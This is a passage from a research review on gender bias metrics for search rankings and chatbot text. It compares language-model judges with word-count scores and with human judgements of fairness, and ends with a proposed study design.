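Judging from its accuracy and kappa, the word count recognised nearly all the neutral documents but flagged only about 170 of the roughly 470 gendered ones. The most likely cause is again the threshold, because the documents are short and many may contain only one gendered word. The gap between 0.86 and 0.27 therefore reflects how this particular word count works more than the limits of word counts in general. A search for the 16 words would probably be more accurate than GPT-4o, which reached 91%.

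Mousavian and colleagues also used this dataset to check whether stereotypes mislead the judges. GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of the items with stereotypes about women and 87% of those about men. Mixtral had the largest gap in the other direction, with 63% for women and 76% for men. There were only 120 items about women and 54 about men, so even Mixtral's gap could be due to chance.

The dataset has other limits, which its creators acknowledge. It treats gender as binary, and the query writer and both reviewers were women with a Western background.

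### From labels to a ranking score

Mousavian and colleagues then turned the three labels into a score for ranked lists, called Class-wise Weighted Exposure (CWEx). The exposure of a label, $E$, is the share of the total position weight that belongs to passages with that label, using the same position discount as NFaiRR. The score is

$$\text{CWEx}=\alpha\,E_{neutral}-(1-\alpha)\,\left|E_{male}-E_{female}\right|$$

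where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the researcher chooses. A higher α gives more credit for neutral passages, and a lower one puts more weight on the gap between men and women. The best possible score is α, for a list of neutral passages, and the worst is α − 1, for a list about only one gender. Scores with different values of α are therefore not comparable.

| Labels of passages 1 to 4 | CWEx with α = 0.5 | CWEx with α = 0.2 |
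|---|---|---|
| Male, female, male, female | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Male, male, male, male | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Neutral, neutral, neutral, male | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Neutral in all four | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Unlike NFaiRR, CWEx gives the mixed list in the first row and the all-male list different scores. But it still rates neutral passages better than an even mix of men and women unless α is 0. The researchers suggest choosing α to suit the subject, with a lower value where a mix of genders matters more.

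For the MS MARCO queries, the paper calculates CWEx from crowdworkers' labels rather than a language-model judge's. The results therefore allow rankers to be compared without a word list, but they do not show how well CWEx works with automatic labels. The table covers the 20 queries from the larger set. The paper gives CWEx for three values of α, which is enough to work out its two components.

| | NFaiRR | CWEx with α = 0.5 | Neutral exposure, worked out | Gender gap, worked out | Gender gap, as published |
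|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.878 | 0.093 | 0.48 | 0.290 | 0.035 |
| BERT | 0.922 | 0.165 | 0.59 | 0.264 | 0.009 |
| MiniLM | 0.915 | 0.170 | 0.59 | 0.246 | 0.034 |
| TinyBERT | 0.926 | 0.155 | 0.60 | 0.288 | 0.012 |

BM25 comes last on both scores, for the sensitive queries as well. This supports the idea that BM25 returns more gendered passages than neural rankers do, but only modestly, because each set has only 20 queries and there are no significance tests.

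The published gender gaps are much smaller than the ones inside CWEx, most likely because the researchers averaged signed gaps over the queries, so male-leaning and female-leaning lists cancelled out, as they do in RaB. The researchers call BERT the fairest ranker on all three query sets if only the gender gap matters, but MiniLM has the smallest gap on two of the three when opposite gaps cannot cancel.

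### Comparing chatbots' answers about men and women

*Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024) compared a language-model judge with a word-based score on chatbot text. A language model wrote provocative statements about gender, and each statement had a counterpart with the genders reversed. Six chatbots responded to about 500 of these pairs. GPT-4o rated the bias in each response from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme), and the researchers averaged the differences within pairs to get a judge gap. They did the same with scores from VADER, the sentiment lexicon.

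One statement was that a boy is naturally more inclined towards science than a girl. Llama 2 7B rejected it as an unfair generalisation, and the judge scored that response 0. When the statement favoured the girl, Llama 2 7B accepted it and suggested ways to phrase the idea, and the judge scored that response 3. VADER scored both responses at about 0.99 because both were polite and positive.

Crowdworkers read pairs of responses and decided whether they conveyed similar or different ideas.

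| | Pairs that people found different | Judge gap | VADER gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1% | 0.69 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.2% | 0.67 | 0.183 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 0.67 | 0.216 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.3% | 0.593 | 0.246 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.1% | 0.559 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4 | 5.1% | 0.517 | 0.203 |

The judge gap ranks the chatbots almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The VADER gap's correlation with the human ranking is about −0.09.

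This result is less decisive than it looks because it covers only six chatbots, and the middle three differ by about half a percentage point. With about 100 pairs per chatbot, a single pair could change their order. The researchers also chose pairs on which the two metrics disagreed, with a large judge gap and a small VADER gap or the reverse. That is a sensible way to test which metric people agree with, but the result may not carry over to ordinary responses.

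People also barely agreed with each other when they rated single responses for stereotypes, bias and similar qualities, with kappa between 0.01 and 0.20. A majority label for any one response would therefore mean little, but an average over 100 responses can still be informative. There is some sign that it was, because for all four chatbots with published average human bias ratings, people and the judge agreed on whether the male or female prompts drew more biased responses.

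### Better agreement on gender than on race

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested GPT-4o as a judge of stereotyping in chatbot answers. They had chatbots answer the same request from users with different names, such as Mary and John. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. The score runs from 1, for a stereotype, to −1, for the same stereotype in reverse.

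The researchers then asked crowdworkers to rate about 50 pairs of answers for gender and did similar studies for race. They compared the average human ratings with those of GPT-4o and other judges. The table gives the correlations for some of these judges.

| Judge | Women and men | Asian and white | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
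| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The larger models agreed well with people on gender but less well on race. The smallest Llama was the worst judge of gender here but the best judge of MSMGenderBias passages, so a model that works as a judge for one task may fail at another.

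The gender correlation of 0.86 probably overstates how well the judge would do on ordinary conversations. The researchers chose pairs from across the range of scores, but they detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of random pairs. A high correlation is easier to get when a sample includes many clear cases.

GPT-4o could also assign 100% probability to one answer when people hardly noticed a difference. It did this when asked which of two grammar corrections used simpler language, while 55% of people chose the other correction. The researchers therefore treat their findings about style as a proof of concept.

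### Tests of newer judges

Judges have improved since GPT-4o. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 sorted 720 responses about topics such as hiring and housing into "equal", "privileged" and "marginalized". Its labels matched those of one of the paper's authors 98.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.978. That author had not seen the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses. For *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two authors checked how GPT-5.4-mini labelled 150 responses for stereotypes and other features. Each agreed with the judge nearly as closely as with the other author.

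These results suggest that a current model can apply the researchers' definition of bias very consistently, but they do not show that anyone else would accept that definition. The judges were also not perfectly repeatable. *Redirected, Not Removed* ran GPT-5.4-mini twice on 200 responses with the randomness setting at zero, and the model's stereotype label changed for 12 of them.

Language-model judges seem to do more than count gendered words. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used GPT-4o to find gender differences across 19 categories of persuasive language, then ran the judge again after replacing terms such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones. The two sets of findings had a correlation of about 0.99. Switching the judge to Qwen2.5 72B changed the findings more, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

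A judge may have biases of its own, however. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces a benchmark for 12 such biases, including preferences related to gender and race. Most of the judges tested were prone to many of them, and even a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly prone to several. The benchmark tests judges that choose between answers, so it doesn't measure how often such preferences distort a judge's labels when it marks text as biased or unbiased.

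The wording of the prompt may also matter because it can signal that a model is being tested for bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models used for people with certain physical features. Mentioning gender or phrasing the prompt as a test question changed the pronouns considerably. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different pronouns), the change averaged about 0.5 for most models. They used "they" more and "he" less, as if trained to recognize a bias test. The experiment did not involve judges, but a judge's prompt nearly always mentions bias, so its labels may be affected in a similar way.

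Spelling can also affect the labels. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,822 answers to questions about two named people, such as "Who lacked the stamina?" Four judges decided whether each answer picked one of the people or neither. The researchers treated picking someone as biased, since the question gave no good reason to. They then added typing errors to roughly 30% of the words and ran the judges again.

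| Judge | Changed from neutral to biased | Changed from biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Typing errors made the two weaker judges report much more bias, while GPT-5.4 changed few labels, with no clear lean in either direction. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole answer to call it neutral but needs only a single phrase to call it biased. They did not have people read the misspelled answers, and some judges may simply have had trouble matching misspelled names. Still, anyone who uses a small model to compare tidy web pages with forum posts could mistake bad spelling for bias.

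### Whose judgement the labels record

A language-model judge can only match people's labels as well as people match each other, and those labels depend partly on who people are and what they believe. One rater might object to any focus on men, while another might object only to demeaning remarks. Kumar and colleagues told their crowdworkers to set aside personal biases, but the workers still agreed very little with each other.

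Groups of raters do not always differ. In the OpenAI study, women and men gave similar average ratings of gender stereotypes, and both sets correlated strongly with the judge's ratings. For each comparison by race, Eloundou and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people from the two groups, which at least prevents one group from outvoting the other.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a more uniform panel for *StereoTales*. They had 23 language models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages, then looked for characteristics that occurred together unusually often, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. They found 1,580 such associations and asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate from 1 to 5 how far each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. The 23 models answered the same question.

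The average ratings from people and models had a rank correlation of 0.62. On average, the models rated associations involving gender as 0.12 points more harmful than people did. They rated those involving age, religion, immigration status or income as 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful. These gaps are small, but they suggest that a judge tested only on gender may underrate the harm of stereotypes about other groups.

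About 90% of the raters were white. The researchers argue that a worldwide panel would have disagreed more, making the averages less useful. That is a fair reason to use British raters if the aim is a stable reference point, but disagreement between communities is also evidence about who finds a stereotype harmful. The researchers acknowledge that British raters may miss stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise at once.

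Texts can also get different labels because of how their authors write. Ryu and colleagues cite earlier research in which features of African American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings. A judge that matched such labels perfectly would reproduce the raters' prejudice.

Combining labels hides much of this. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful only if its median rating was at least 4. If three of eight raters gave an association a 5 and the other five gave it a 2, it would count as harmless. They chose this strict rule to avoid overstating the number of harmful stereotypes, and 15% of the associations still counted as harmful.

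A majority vote among three people has a similar effect. If a share $p$ of all readers would call a passage biased, and the three raters are a random sample of those readers, the chance that the majority calls it biased is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=p^2(3-2p)$$

If 30% of readers object to a passage, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen readers object is 0.22. Under a majority vote, the passage therefore has a 78% chance of being labelled "neutral", the same label as a passage that nobody objects to.

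The make-up of the panel matters too. Suppose 60% of women and 10% of men find a passage unfair. The chance of a "biased" label is 28% if the pool of raters has equal numbers of women and men, but 10% if 80% of the pool are men. A judge trained or tested on these labels would appear more accurate if it ignored what most women thought. Publishing every individual rating, with basic facts about the raters, would let other researchers check for this.

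### Measuring the extra work that bias causes

Researchers can also measure how bias harms people instead of asking for their opinions. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, did this for machine translation. They first reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, people just evaluated the output.

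In one study, 88 people, mostly professional translators, corrected Google Translate's translations of English sentences into Italian, Spanish or German. They made two corrected versions of each translation, one that referred to women and one that referred to men. Different people made the two versions, so nobody corrected a sentence they had already seen.

On average, correcting 250 sentences took 2 hours and 27 minutes for the feminine versions and 1 hour and 8 minutes for the masculine ones. The participants had to change 221 of the feminine versions and 64 of the masculine ones. The difference in time was smallest, at 36%, when the English made the person's gender clear. At one typical rate for translators who charge by the amount of editing, the feminine Italian texts would cost about €203 and the masculine ones €177. If translators charged by the word, the price would be the same for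 both, and they would not be paid for the extra editing.

Savoldi and colleagues checked whether an automatic bias score would have predicted this. For each sentence, they scored Google's translation with BLEU against a feminine reference and a masculine one, and took the difference. This score difference correlated at only −0.19 with the difference in editing and −0.18 with the difference in time. The learned metric COMET was even more weakly related to the extra work.

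These correlations are across single sentences, where both BLEU and editing times vary a lot. An automatic score could still correctly show that a system favours masculine forms overall, but it would be a poor guide to how much editing a particular translation will need, or which sentences will need the most.

The study covers one translation system, and every sentence mentions a person whose gender the translation has to express, so the gap would be smaller in most other texts. Extra work is also different from perceived unfairness, since someone might resent a single wrong ending that takes a second to fix, and a professional might correct dozens without much thought.

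## What users notice and judge unfair in ranked results

A page of search results can be skewed even if none of its passages is, so labels for single passages can't show how people react to a whole list. Researchers have studied whether people notice a skew, whether they call it unfair, how relevant they find the results, which ones they choose and whether their beliefs change. These reactions do not always match. Many people overlook a skew, and some rate stereotypical results as better.

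Most of the evidence comes from image searches and invented rankings of students, with crowdworkers as participants. The studies of gender in search treat gender as binary.

### Noticing a skew

Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, showed grids of nine images to 281 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and asked which keywords would describe each grid. They revealed the queries and that the images came from Google only afterwards, so participants described the images without thinking about search engines or bias. Participants then rated each set of results from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective).

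The analysis covers four queries whose results showed mostly one gender, plus a neutral query, "hot air balloon". It counts any rating from 1 to 4 as "not objective".

| Query | Mostly showed | Rated not objective, out of 280 people |
|---|---|---|
| warm person | Women | 92 (33%) |
| smart person | Men | 70 (25%) |
| anxious person | Women | 60 (21%) |
| aggressive person | Men | 59 (21%) |
| hot air balloon | – | 28 (10%) |

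At least two thirds of the participants therefore accepted each skewed set as objective. One person in ten also objected to the balloons, so the gender skew may explain only 11 to 23 percentage points of the objections. Even that range could be too high, because some people may think no photograph can show objectively whether someone is warm or smart.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about two kinds of sexism. Hostile sexism is an openly negative view of women, while benevolent sexism is a positive view that confines them to traditional roles. After adjusting for country, age, gender and experience, each extra point of benevolent sexism lowered the odds of a "not objective" rating by 54% for "smart person" and 40% for "warm person". Benevolent sexism did not predict the ratings for "aggressive person" or "anxious person", and hostile sexism had no significant effect on any query.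 The paper's conclusion that sexist people are less likely to recognise gender bias therefore applies only to benevolent sexism and to two of the four skewed queries.

The ratings also can't distinguish people who did not see the imbalance from people who saw it and found it natural. One result suggests that some participants found it natural. Those who correctly guessed the query "smart person" or "warm person" from the images scored higher on both kinds of sexism than those who didn't. They may have guessed the query because the images matched their idea of a smart or warm person.

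People can also misjudge a difference they are looking for. Han, Shah and Saelid (2021), in *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, showed people pairs of search pages. One was a real page of ten Bing results, and the other was a copy in which a program had replaced three results with lower-ranked ones, usually from the less covered of two subtopics. The study concerns bias towards a subtopic, not a social group.

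The analysis covers 111 participants, who made 2,134 choices and gave a reason after each. They noticed no difference in 10% of cases, and in another 19% they noticed one but chose at random. Those who said they had picked the page with more variety were often wrong. People gave this reason for 28% of their choices of the altered page, but also for 27% of their choices of the real one. Han and colleagues suggest that the replacements may have been too similar to the original results, or that people disagreed about what counts as variety.

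Users also find it hard to see which group a ranking favours. In *Help or Hinder?*, Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people three rankings of the same 30 students, from five racial groups. Half used a program that displayed fairness scores, and the other half used a version without them.

| Task | With fairness scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Find both groups that a ranking favours | 84% | 23% |
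| Pick the most unfair of three rankings | 83% | 40% |
| Pick the ranking that most favours white students | 97% | 81% |

Without the scores, people picked the most unfair ranking only slightly more often than the 33% expected from guessing. They did much better when the question named a group to check. This suggests that people can confirm a skew when told which group to check, but often won't notice it on their own.

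However, the correct answer to the second task was defined as the ranking with the worst fairness score, so some of the errors may be disagreements about what unfairness means. One participant who did not see the scores chose a ranking because it placed black students very low, whereas the score compares the most favoured group with the least favoured one.

### Calling a ranking unfair

In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 participants in the United States to rate the fairness of proposed rankings of eight students, from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (completely fair). The top student would receive a scholarship of $8,000 and the last one $1,000. Participants saw each student's grade and group, which was either real (black or white) or invented ("purple" or "yellow"). The instructions said that a committee had decided the order.

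The researchers built the rankings to score well or badly on two fairness metrics. Attribute Rank Parity (ARP) looks at every pair of students from different groups, and a group wins a pair when its member ranks higher. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of these pairs that each group wins, then

$$\text{ARP}=|w_A-w_B|$$

The other metric has the long name Normalised Discounted Cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). It compares each group's share of the top one, top two, top three and so on with its share of the whole list:

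$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g s_g(i)\,\log\frac{s_g(i)}{s_g(n)}$$

Here $s_g(i)$ is group g's share of the top i places, n is the length of the list and Z is the sum of the position weights, which are the same as in NFaiRR. The best score on both metrics is 0.

The metrics can disagree because NDKL gives more weight to the top of the list. Suppose four white and four black students are ranked white, white, black, black, black, black, white, white. Each group wins 8 of the 16 mixed pairs, so ARP is a perfect 0, but NDKL penalises the list because the first two students are both white. If the groups alternate instead, the group that comes first wins 10 pairs and the other wins 6. ARP is then 0.25, while NDKL is as low as it can be for two groups of this size.

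Participants cared more about grades than about either metric. One ranking put all four students from one group above all four from the other, which gave it the worst possible score of 1 on both metrics. People still rated it among the fairest because it followed the students' grades. They also gave a high rating to another ranking that followed the grades and scored 0 on both metrics.

Among the rankings on which the metrics disagreed, people tended to prefer the ones that were fair according to NDKL. But these rankings were often closer to the order of the students' grades. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of students each ranking put in a different order from their grades, and how many of the study's comparisons favoured each metric.

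| Group sizes | Pairs out of grade order, two NDKL-fair rankings | Pairs out of grade order, two ARP-fair rankings | Comparisons favouring NDKL | Comparisons favouring ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 3 and 6 | 7 and 8 | 59 | 5 |
| 6 and 2 | 11 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 40 | 22 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 36 | 27 |

NDKL's lead was largest for equal groups, although fewer of the individual differences were statistically significant there. Both of its rankings for those groups were closer to the order of the students' grades than ARP's were. With groups of six and two, one of the NDKL rankings listed the students in order of their grades. The researchers say that NDKL did better in this case mainly because it stayed closer to the grades. The study is therefore weak evidence that people judge fairness the way NDKL measures it.

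Participants rated two of the rankings differently depending on the students' race. When a ranking by grades placed six black students above two white students, 92% of participants gave it a rating of at least 4, compared with 70% when the races were reversed. Another ranking moved some lower-scoring students above higher-scoring ones. It got a rating of at least 4 from 18% of participants when the higher-scoring group was white and from 5% when it was black. People seem to have been slightly more willing to accept a ranking that favoured black students, perhaps because they considered past disadvantage. NDKL and ARP cannot reflect such a judgement, because swapping the group names leaves both scores unchanged.

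The participants' comments also show different ideas of fairness. Some objected to any ranking that did not follow merit, and one was surprised to see a student who had barely passed ranked above students with grades in the 80s. Others accepted that social and economic background could matter but wanted the committee to explain how it had used this information.

A later study, *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings* (Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), removed the grades and got the opposite result. It showed 224 people pairs of lists made up of yellow and purple squares and asked which list was fairer. Each person judged 194 pairs, with either 20 or 100 candidates per list, for a total of about 43,000 judgements. The paper's figure of 173,824 would be right only if everyone had completed all four versions of the study.

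The researchers estimated the smallest difference in a metric's score that people could reliably detect. A lower threshold means people could detect differences more easily.

| | ARP | NDKL |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of 100 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Lists of 20 | 0.08 to 0.39 | 0.10 to 0.56 |

The paper concludes that ARP matches people's perceptions better, but the thresholds depend on each metric's scale. Squaring a score would keep the lists in the same order but change the thresholds, so a difference of 0.1 in ARP may not be comparable to a difference of 0.1 in NDKL. The participants had also completed 12 practice pairs and then learned whether they had chosen the list that scored as fairer on the metric, so some of their later agreement with the metric may come from this training.

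People's disagreements with a metric are more informative because they persisted despite the practice. In one pair of 20-candidate lists, NDKL was 0.4 for one list and 0.8 for the other, but 79% of participants chose the second as fairer. Many participants said they had looked for evenly spread colours or avoided long blocks of one colour. These strategies are reasonable when a list contains only colours, but they leave out the grades that dominated people's judgements in *Balancing Act*.

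Such studies are hard to combine because their contexts and wording differ. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of whether people consider algorithms' decisions fair, mostly in areas such as criminal justice and hiring. Seven measured fairness with a single question, and 16 adapted questionnaires about decisions made by people. The reviewers found no validated scale that covers the different aspects of perceived fairness in algorithms. At least 23 of the studies took place in the United States.

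The fairness preferences in the review also vary with the situation. In one experiment on predicting crime and skin cancer, most people's choices fitted a rule that gives each group the same rate of positive predictions. In two studies of loans, people thought it fairest to divide the money in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. Two other studies found that people tend to consider an algorithm fairer when its decision benefits them. This matters for rankings because the person searching and the people in the results have different interests, so an employer may be happy with a list that a job candidate on the second page finds unfair.

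### Rating relevance

People may react to a gender skew without being asked about fairness, for example by rating some results as less useful. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, tested this with six queries from Grep-BiasIR, each tied to a gender stereotype. For each query, they used one relevant and one non-relevant document, each in a male and a female version. Crowdworkers in the United States saw a query with a single result and rated the result from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

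Fifty people rated each version. The table gives the average ratings, with the female version first. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the gender in the document had no effect.

| Query | Stereotype | Relevant document, female / male | p | Non-relevant document, female / male | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what is considered plus size | Female | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.621 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.048 |
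| how to become ceo | Male | 1.62 / 1.74 | 0.690 | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.140 |
| when do babies start eating whole food | Female | 1.74 / 1.64 | 0.740 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.330 |
| what is the IQ of a gifted person | Male | 1.70 / 1.88 | 0.346 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.346 |
| how to easily clean at home | Female | 2.10 / 1.76 | 0.053 | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.141 |
| how to build muscles | Male | 1.38 / 1.48 | 0.628 | 0.98 / 1.30 | 0.079 |

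For relevant documents, the version that matched the stereotype got the higher rating for five of the six queries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If gender had no effect, at least five of the six differences would still be in this direction 11% of the time. The version that matched the stereotype scored 0.13 points higher on average, while relevant documents scored about 0.85 points higher than non-relevant ones, so any effect of gender was small compared with the effect of content.

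The largest of these differences was for the query about cleaning, where the female version mentioned a "Housewife" and the male version a "Houseman". Krieg and colleagues think this difference arose because people expect women to do the housework. They may be right, but some raters may have marked the male version down because "houseman" is an unusual word.

The only significant result went against the stereotype. For "what is considered plus size", people rated the male version of a non-relevant document higher. Its text said that many men are underweight "even if it does not seem so", and the researchers suggest that people found this more surprising, and so more interesting, when it was about men. The result could also be due to chance. Even if gender never matters, 12 comparisons have a 46% probability of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, assuming the comparisons are independent.

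The male version of the non-relevant document scored higher for all six queries, whatever the stereotype. That would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so the difference may be real, but stereotypes can't explain it.

Krieg and colleagues also compared ten women with ten men on two of the queries. They found no significant effect of the raters' gender on their responses to the male and female versions, but with so few people they could have missed even a fairly large difference. They conclude that biased results influence relevance ratings, especially for queries with a female stereotype. In their discussion, however, they say that the study can't support reliable conclusions, and this more cautious reading fits the data better.

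Evidence from image searches is clearer. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson made sets of eight images for each of 45 occupations and varied the share of women in them. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each set matched the search term, and gave higher ratings when the set leaned towards the gender that dominates the occupation in the United States.

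In the published model, for an occupation that is 90% male, an evenly split set has about 60% lower odds of a higher rating than an all-male set, and an all-female set has more than 80% lower odds. For an occupation that is half female, ratings for all-male and all-female sets did not differ significantly. Women and men gave similar ratings.

An even split would get the best possible score from RaB and a good one from TExFAIR. People searching for images of a male-dominated job might still consider it a worse result. The question was about how well the images matched the search term, so their judgement does not make the split less fair.

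Kay's study probably found a clearer effect than Krieg's because its participants saw eight pictures at once, which makes the share of each gender obvious. A single text result with "men" instead of "women" is a much weaker signal.

### Choosing results

In the same experiment, Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose one of the eight images for a business presentation. They were more likely to choose an image that matched the occupation's majority gender. For an occupation that is 80% one gender, the model's estimated odds of choosing an image of that gender are 1.4 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing a similar image of the other gender.

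The quality of the images could have caused this preference. Kay and colleagues noticed that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised and almost certainly did not show real workers. Other raters had also judged images matching the majority gender to look more professional, competent and trustworthy on average. The researchers therefore adjusted for eight such qualities. The preference remained, although the evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.025). There was stronger statistical evidence that people preferred images that looked competent and did not look "weird".

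The participants may also have been trying to communicate clearly. Someone who doesn't think nurses should be women may still choose a picture of a woman because the audience will recognise her job at once. But if many people choose this way, stereotypical images will spread further than others, whatever their reasons.

Han and colleagues measured which of two whole pages people chose. When the three replacements were among the top five results, people chose the real Bing page 56.6% of the time. When the replacements were in the bottom five, people chose each page equally often. This supports giving more weight to higher positions, as ARaB, NFaiRR and TExFAIR do, though it doesn't show which weights are right.

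It is less clear that people preferred the more biased page. The replacements came from further down Bing's ranking, so they were probably less relevant as well as more varied. Many participants said the real page was more relevant or reliable. To separate the effect of relevance from that of bias, a study would need equally relevant replacements. The preference is also small, and the statistical tests may overstate its certainty because they treat all 2,134 choices as independent, even though each person made about 19. The researchers' earlier version of the study found no significant preference.

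### Changing beliefs

Skewed results could affect people who neither notice nor object to them. Kay and colleagues tested this by asking participants what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people images with a manipulated share of women and asked again.

The first estimates were already fairly accurate, with the actual percentages explaining about 72% of their variation. For the second estimates, the researchers fitted the equation

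$$\text{second estimate}=0.074+0.803\times\text{first estimate}+0.070\times\text{share of women in the images}$$

where all the percentages are written as numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose someone first says that 30% of workers in an occupation are women. The equation predicts a second estimate of 31.5% after an all-male set, 35% after an even split and 38.5% after an all-female set. The most extreme change in the images therefore moves the estimate by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 12.

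Real search results were much less extreme. In an earlier part of the study, Kay and colleagues examined Google's top 100 images for each occupation in July 2013. They estimated that an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have about 45% women in its images. According to the equation, one search with this skew of 5 percentage points would change someone's estimate by only about a third of a percentage point.

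Repeated searches might change people's beliefs more than a single search does. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media such as television shapes what people believe about the world. But their participants answered immediately after seeing one set of images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts or grows. It also measured beliefs about how many women do a job, not about whether women are good at it.

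This experiment shows why perceived fairness can't be the only test of a ranking. A set of images can change people's beliefs without seeming unfair to them. If the images match the real workforce, they might improve people's estimates of it but seem unfair to someone who wants equal representation.

### Judgements compared with a metric's score

*Balancing Act*, *Help or Hinder?* and the study of yellow and purple squares all compared people's judgements with fairness metrics that require a group label for each candidate. A program can calculate these metrics exactly when it has the labels, such as whether each student is black or white. To measure bias by counting words, a program must infer from the text whom a passage is about, which adds a source of error that none of the three studies tested.

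Displaying a metric can also change the judgements that researchers want to compare it with. In the last task of *Help or Hinder?*, participants combined three rankings of students into one that did not favour any racial group. Those who saw fairness scores produced rankings with an average ARP of 0.15, compared with 0.31 for those who didn't. They also took about 12 steps instead of 19, and their rankings stayed about as close to the three originals.

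This shows that the program helped people reach a low ARP, but it doesn't show that they agreed with ARP. The version with scores also had a slider that automatically produced rankings with lower ARP. One participant moved it all the way and wrote that "the ranking will be unbiased". Shrestha and colleagues warn that people may trust such a score too much and overlook what it leaves out. A study that uses people's judgements to validate a metric should therefore collect those judgements before participants see the score.

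None of these studies tested a word-count metric against people's judgements of ranked text. Otterbacher and colleagues used LIWC to count social and positive words, but in participants' descriptions of the images, not in search results. Krieg and colleagues came closer by varying the gendered words in text results, but they did not calculate a bias score or show people a ranked list. The neutrality score could not have predicted a preference for the male or female version of a document, because swapping the gendered terms does not change the score.

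Mousavian and colleagues tested a word count against human labels of search results, but only for single passages. They did not ask anyone whether a whole list seemed fair. None of these studies showed participants AI-written search answers. Such answers often merge several sources into one text, so a metric that weights separate results by their rank would not apply directly.

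## What a study of perceived fairness in rankings would need to show

To test whether a word count matches perceived fairness, researchers could show people whole lists of search results, ask how fair each list seems, and compare the answers with a score such as NFaiRR. The conclusions they could draw would depend on how they built the lists and what they asked. The table gives five possible claims, from weakest to strongest. This order and the study design that follows are proposals, although both borrow from published methods.

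| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People notice what the metric counts | When only the gendered terms change, more people mention the gender balance or estimate it correctly |
| People call it unfair | The same change lowers fairness ratings, even though the results are equally relevant |
| The metric predicts people's judgements | Its scores predict fairness ratings for queries that nobody used to design or adjust it |
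| It predicts better than a simpler measure | Adding it to the simpler measure reduces the prediction error on new queries |
| Acting on it reduces harm | People who see re-ranked results make less biased choices, hold less stereotyped beliefs or feel less demeaned than people who see the original results |

The claim about harm is the strongest, but it does not depend on the others. Re-ranking could protect people from a skew they would never have noticed.

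### Lists that separate words from meaning

Search results with one-sided wording probably also contain more stereotypes, so a low fairness rating would not show which of the two people object to. The proposed study would vary wording and stereotypes independently. Each query would have four lists of ten passages, with one list for each kind of passage below. The examples answer the query "what makes a good manager".

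| Gendered terms | Stereotype | Example passage | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | No | "Men and women manage well when they plan ahead." | 1 |
| Even | Yes | "Men manage well, but women are too emotional to lead." | 1 |
| One-sided | No | "A good manager keeps his promises, and he plans ahead." | 0 |
| One-sided | Yes | "A good manager leads because he has a man's authority." | 0 |

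NFaiRR and TExFAIR would both be 1 for the two lists with even wording and 0 for the two with one-sided wording, as long as NFaiRR's background set has ten neutral passages. People who care mainly about stereotypes would disagree with both scores.

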